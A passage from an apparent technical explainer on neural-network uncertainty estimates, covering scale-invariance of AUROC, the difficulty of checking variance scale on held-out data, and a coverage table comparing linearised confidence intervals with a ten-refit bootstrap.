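Linearisation performed nearly as well as the ensemble on the ResNet, but the gap was larger on the vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Linearisation took minutes, while training the transformer ensemble took hours. Using all layers improved Ho far more than it improved HeC3.

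### Ranking and calibration

Like a correlation, an AUROC does not depend on scale. If every variance estimate were 100 times too small, the AUROCs above would not change, but a nominal 95% confidence interval would cover the true value only 16% of the time, even without bias. Misclassification also differs from sampling variance, since an image can be misclassified because of bias or a noisy label even when its prediction hardly varies between training sets.

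Held-out responses cannot easily fix the scale either. In the earlier example, the noise has standard deviation 1 and the prediction has standard error 0.1, so the average squared error on new responses is 1.01 if the prediction is unbiased. Doubling the variance of the prediction would raise this to 1.02. Distinguishing the two values would take about 80,000 held-out points, even if the noise variance were known exactly. Rescaling on held-out data can therefore give good prediction intervals while leaving the confidence interval for f almost untested.

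Simulations avoid this problem because f is known. Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori measured coverage of f using a formula close to Ho, but with the full Hessian in the outer matrices and the noise level σ instead of an estimate from residuals. Like Koh and Liang, they solved for H⁻¹g₀ iteratively. With 1,024 hidden units, the networks had about 12,000 parameters for 10 inputs and 104,000 for 100. The table shows the percentage of test inputs at which the nominal 99% interval contained f, averaged over five datasets. The comparison method is a bootstrap with ten refits.

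| Training points | 10 inputs: linearisation | 10 inputs: bootstrap | 100 inputs: linearisation | 100 inputs: bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.6% | 62.3% | 84.4% | 31.2% |
| 1,000 | 89.8% | 56.6% | 79.6% | 42.2% |
| 10,000 | 96.0% | 82.8% | 96.0% | 59.2% |
| 20,000 | 89.6% | 83.0% | 94.4% | 60.8% |

The comparison is unfair to the bootstrap because its limits came from quantiles of only ten predictions, so they could not extend beyond the smallest and largest. Even when the bootstrap works perfectly, that range contains the target only 9 times in 11, or 82% of the time.

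The linearised intervals were wider than normal-approximation intervals because they come from a bound that holds at any sample size. For a single input at the 99% level, the bound's main term extends 5.1 standard errors either side, compared with 2.58 for a normal interval. Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori widened the intervals further so that they would hold at all test inputs simultaneously. They also tuned the penalty on validation data, using a score that rewards narrow intervals and penalises misses.

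Coverage below 99% therefore indicates substantial error. If every input had the same ratio of bias to standard error, 79.6% coverage at 5.1 standard errors would require a bias of more than four standard errors. Without bias, the estimated standard error would have to be about four times too small. The coverage figures alone are not enough to determine which error was responsible.
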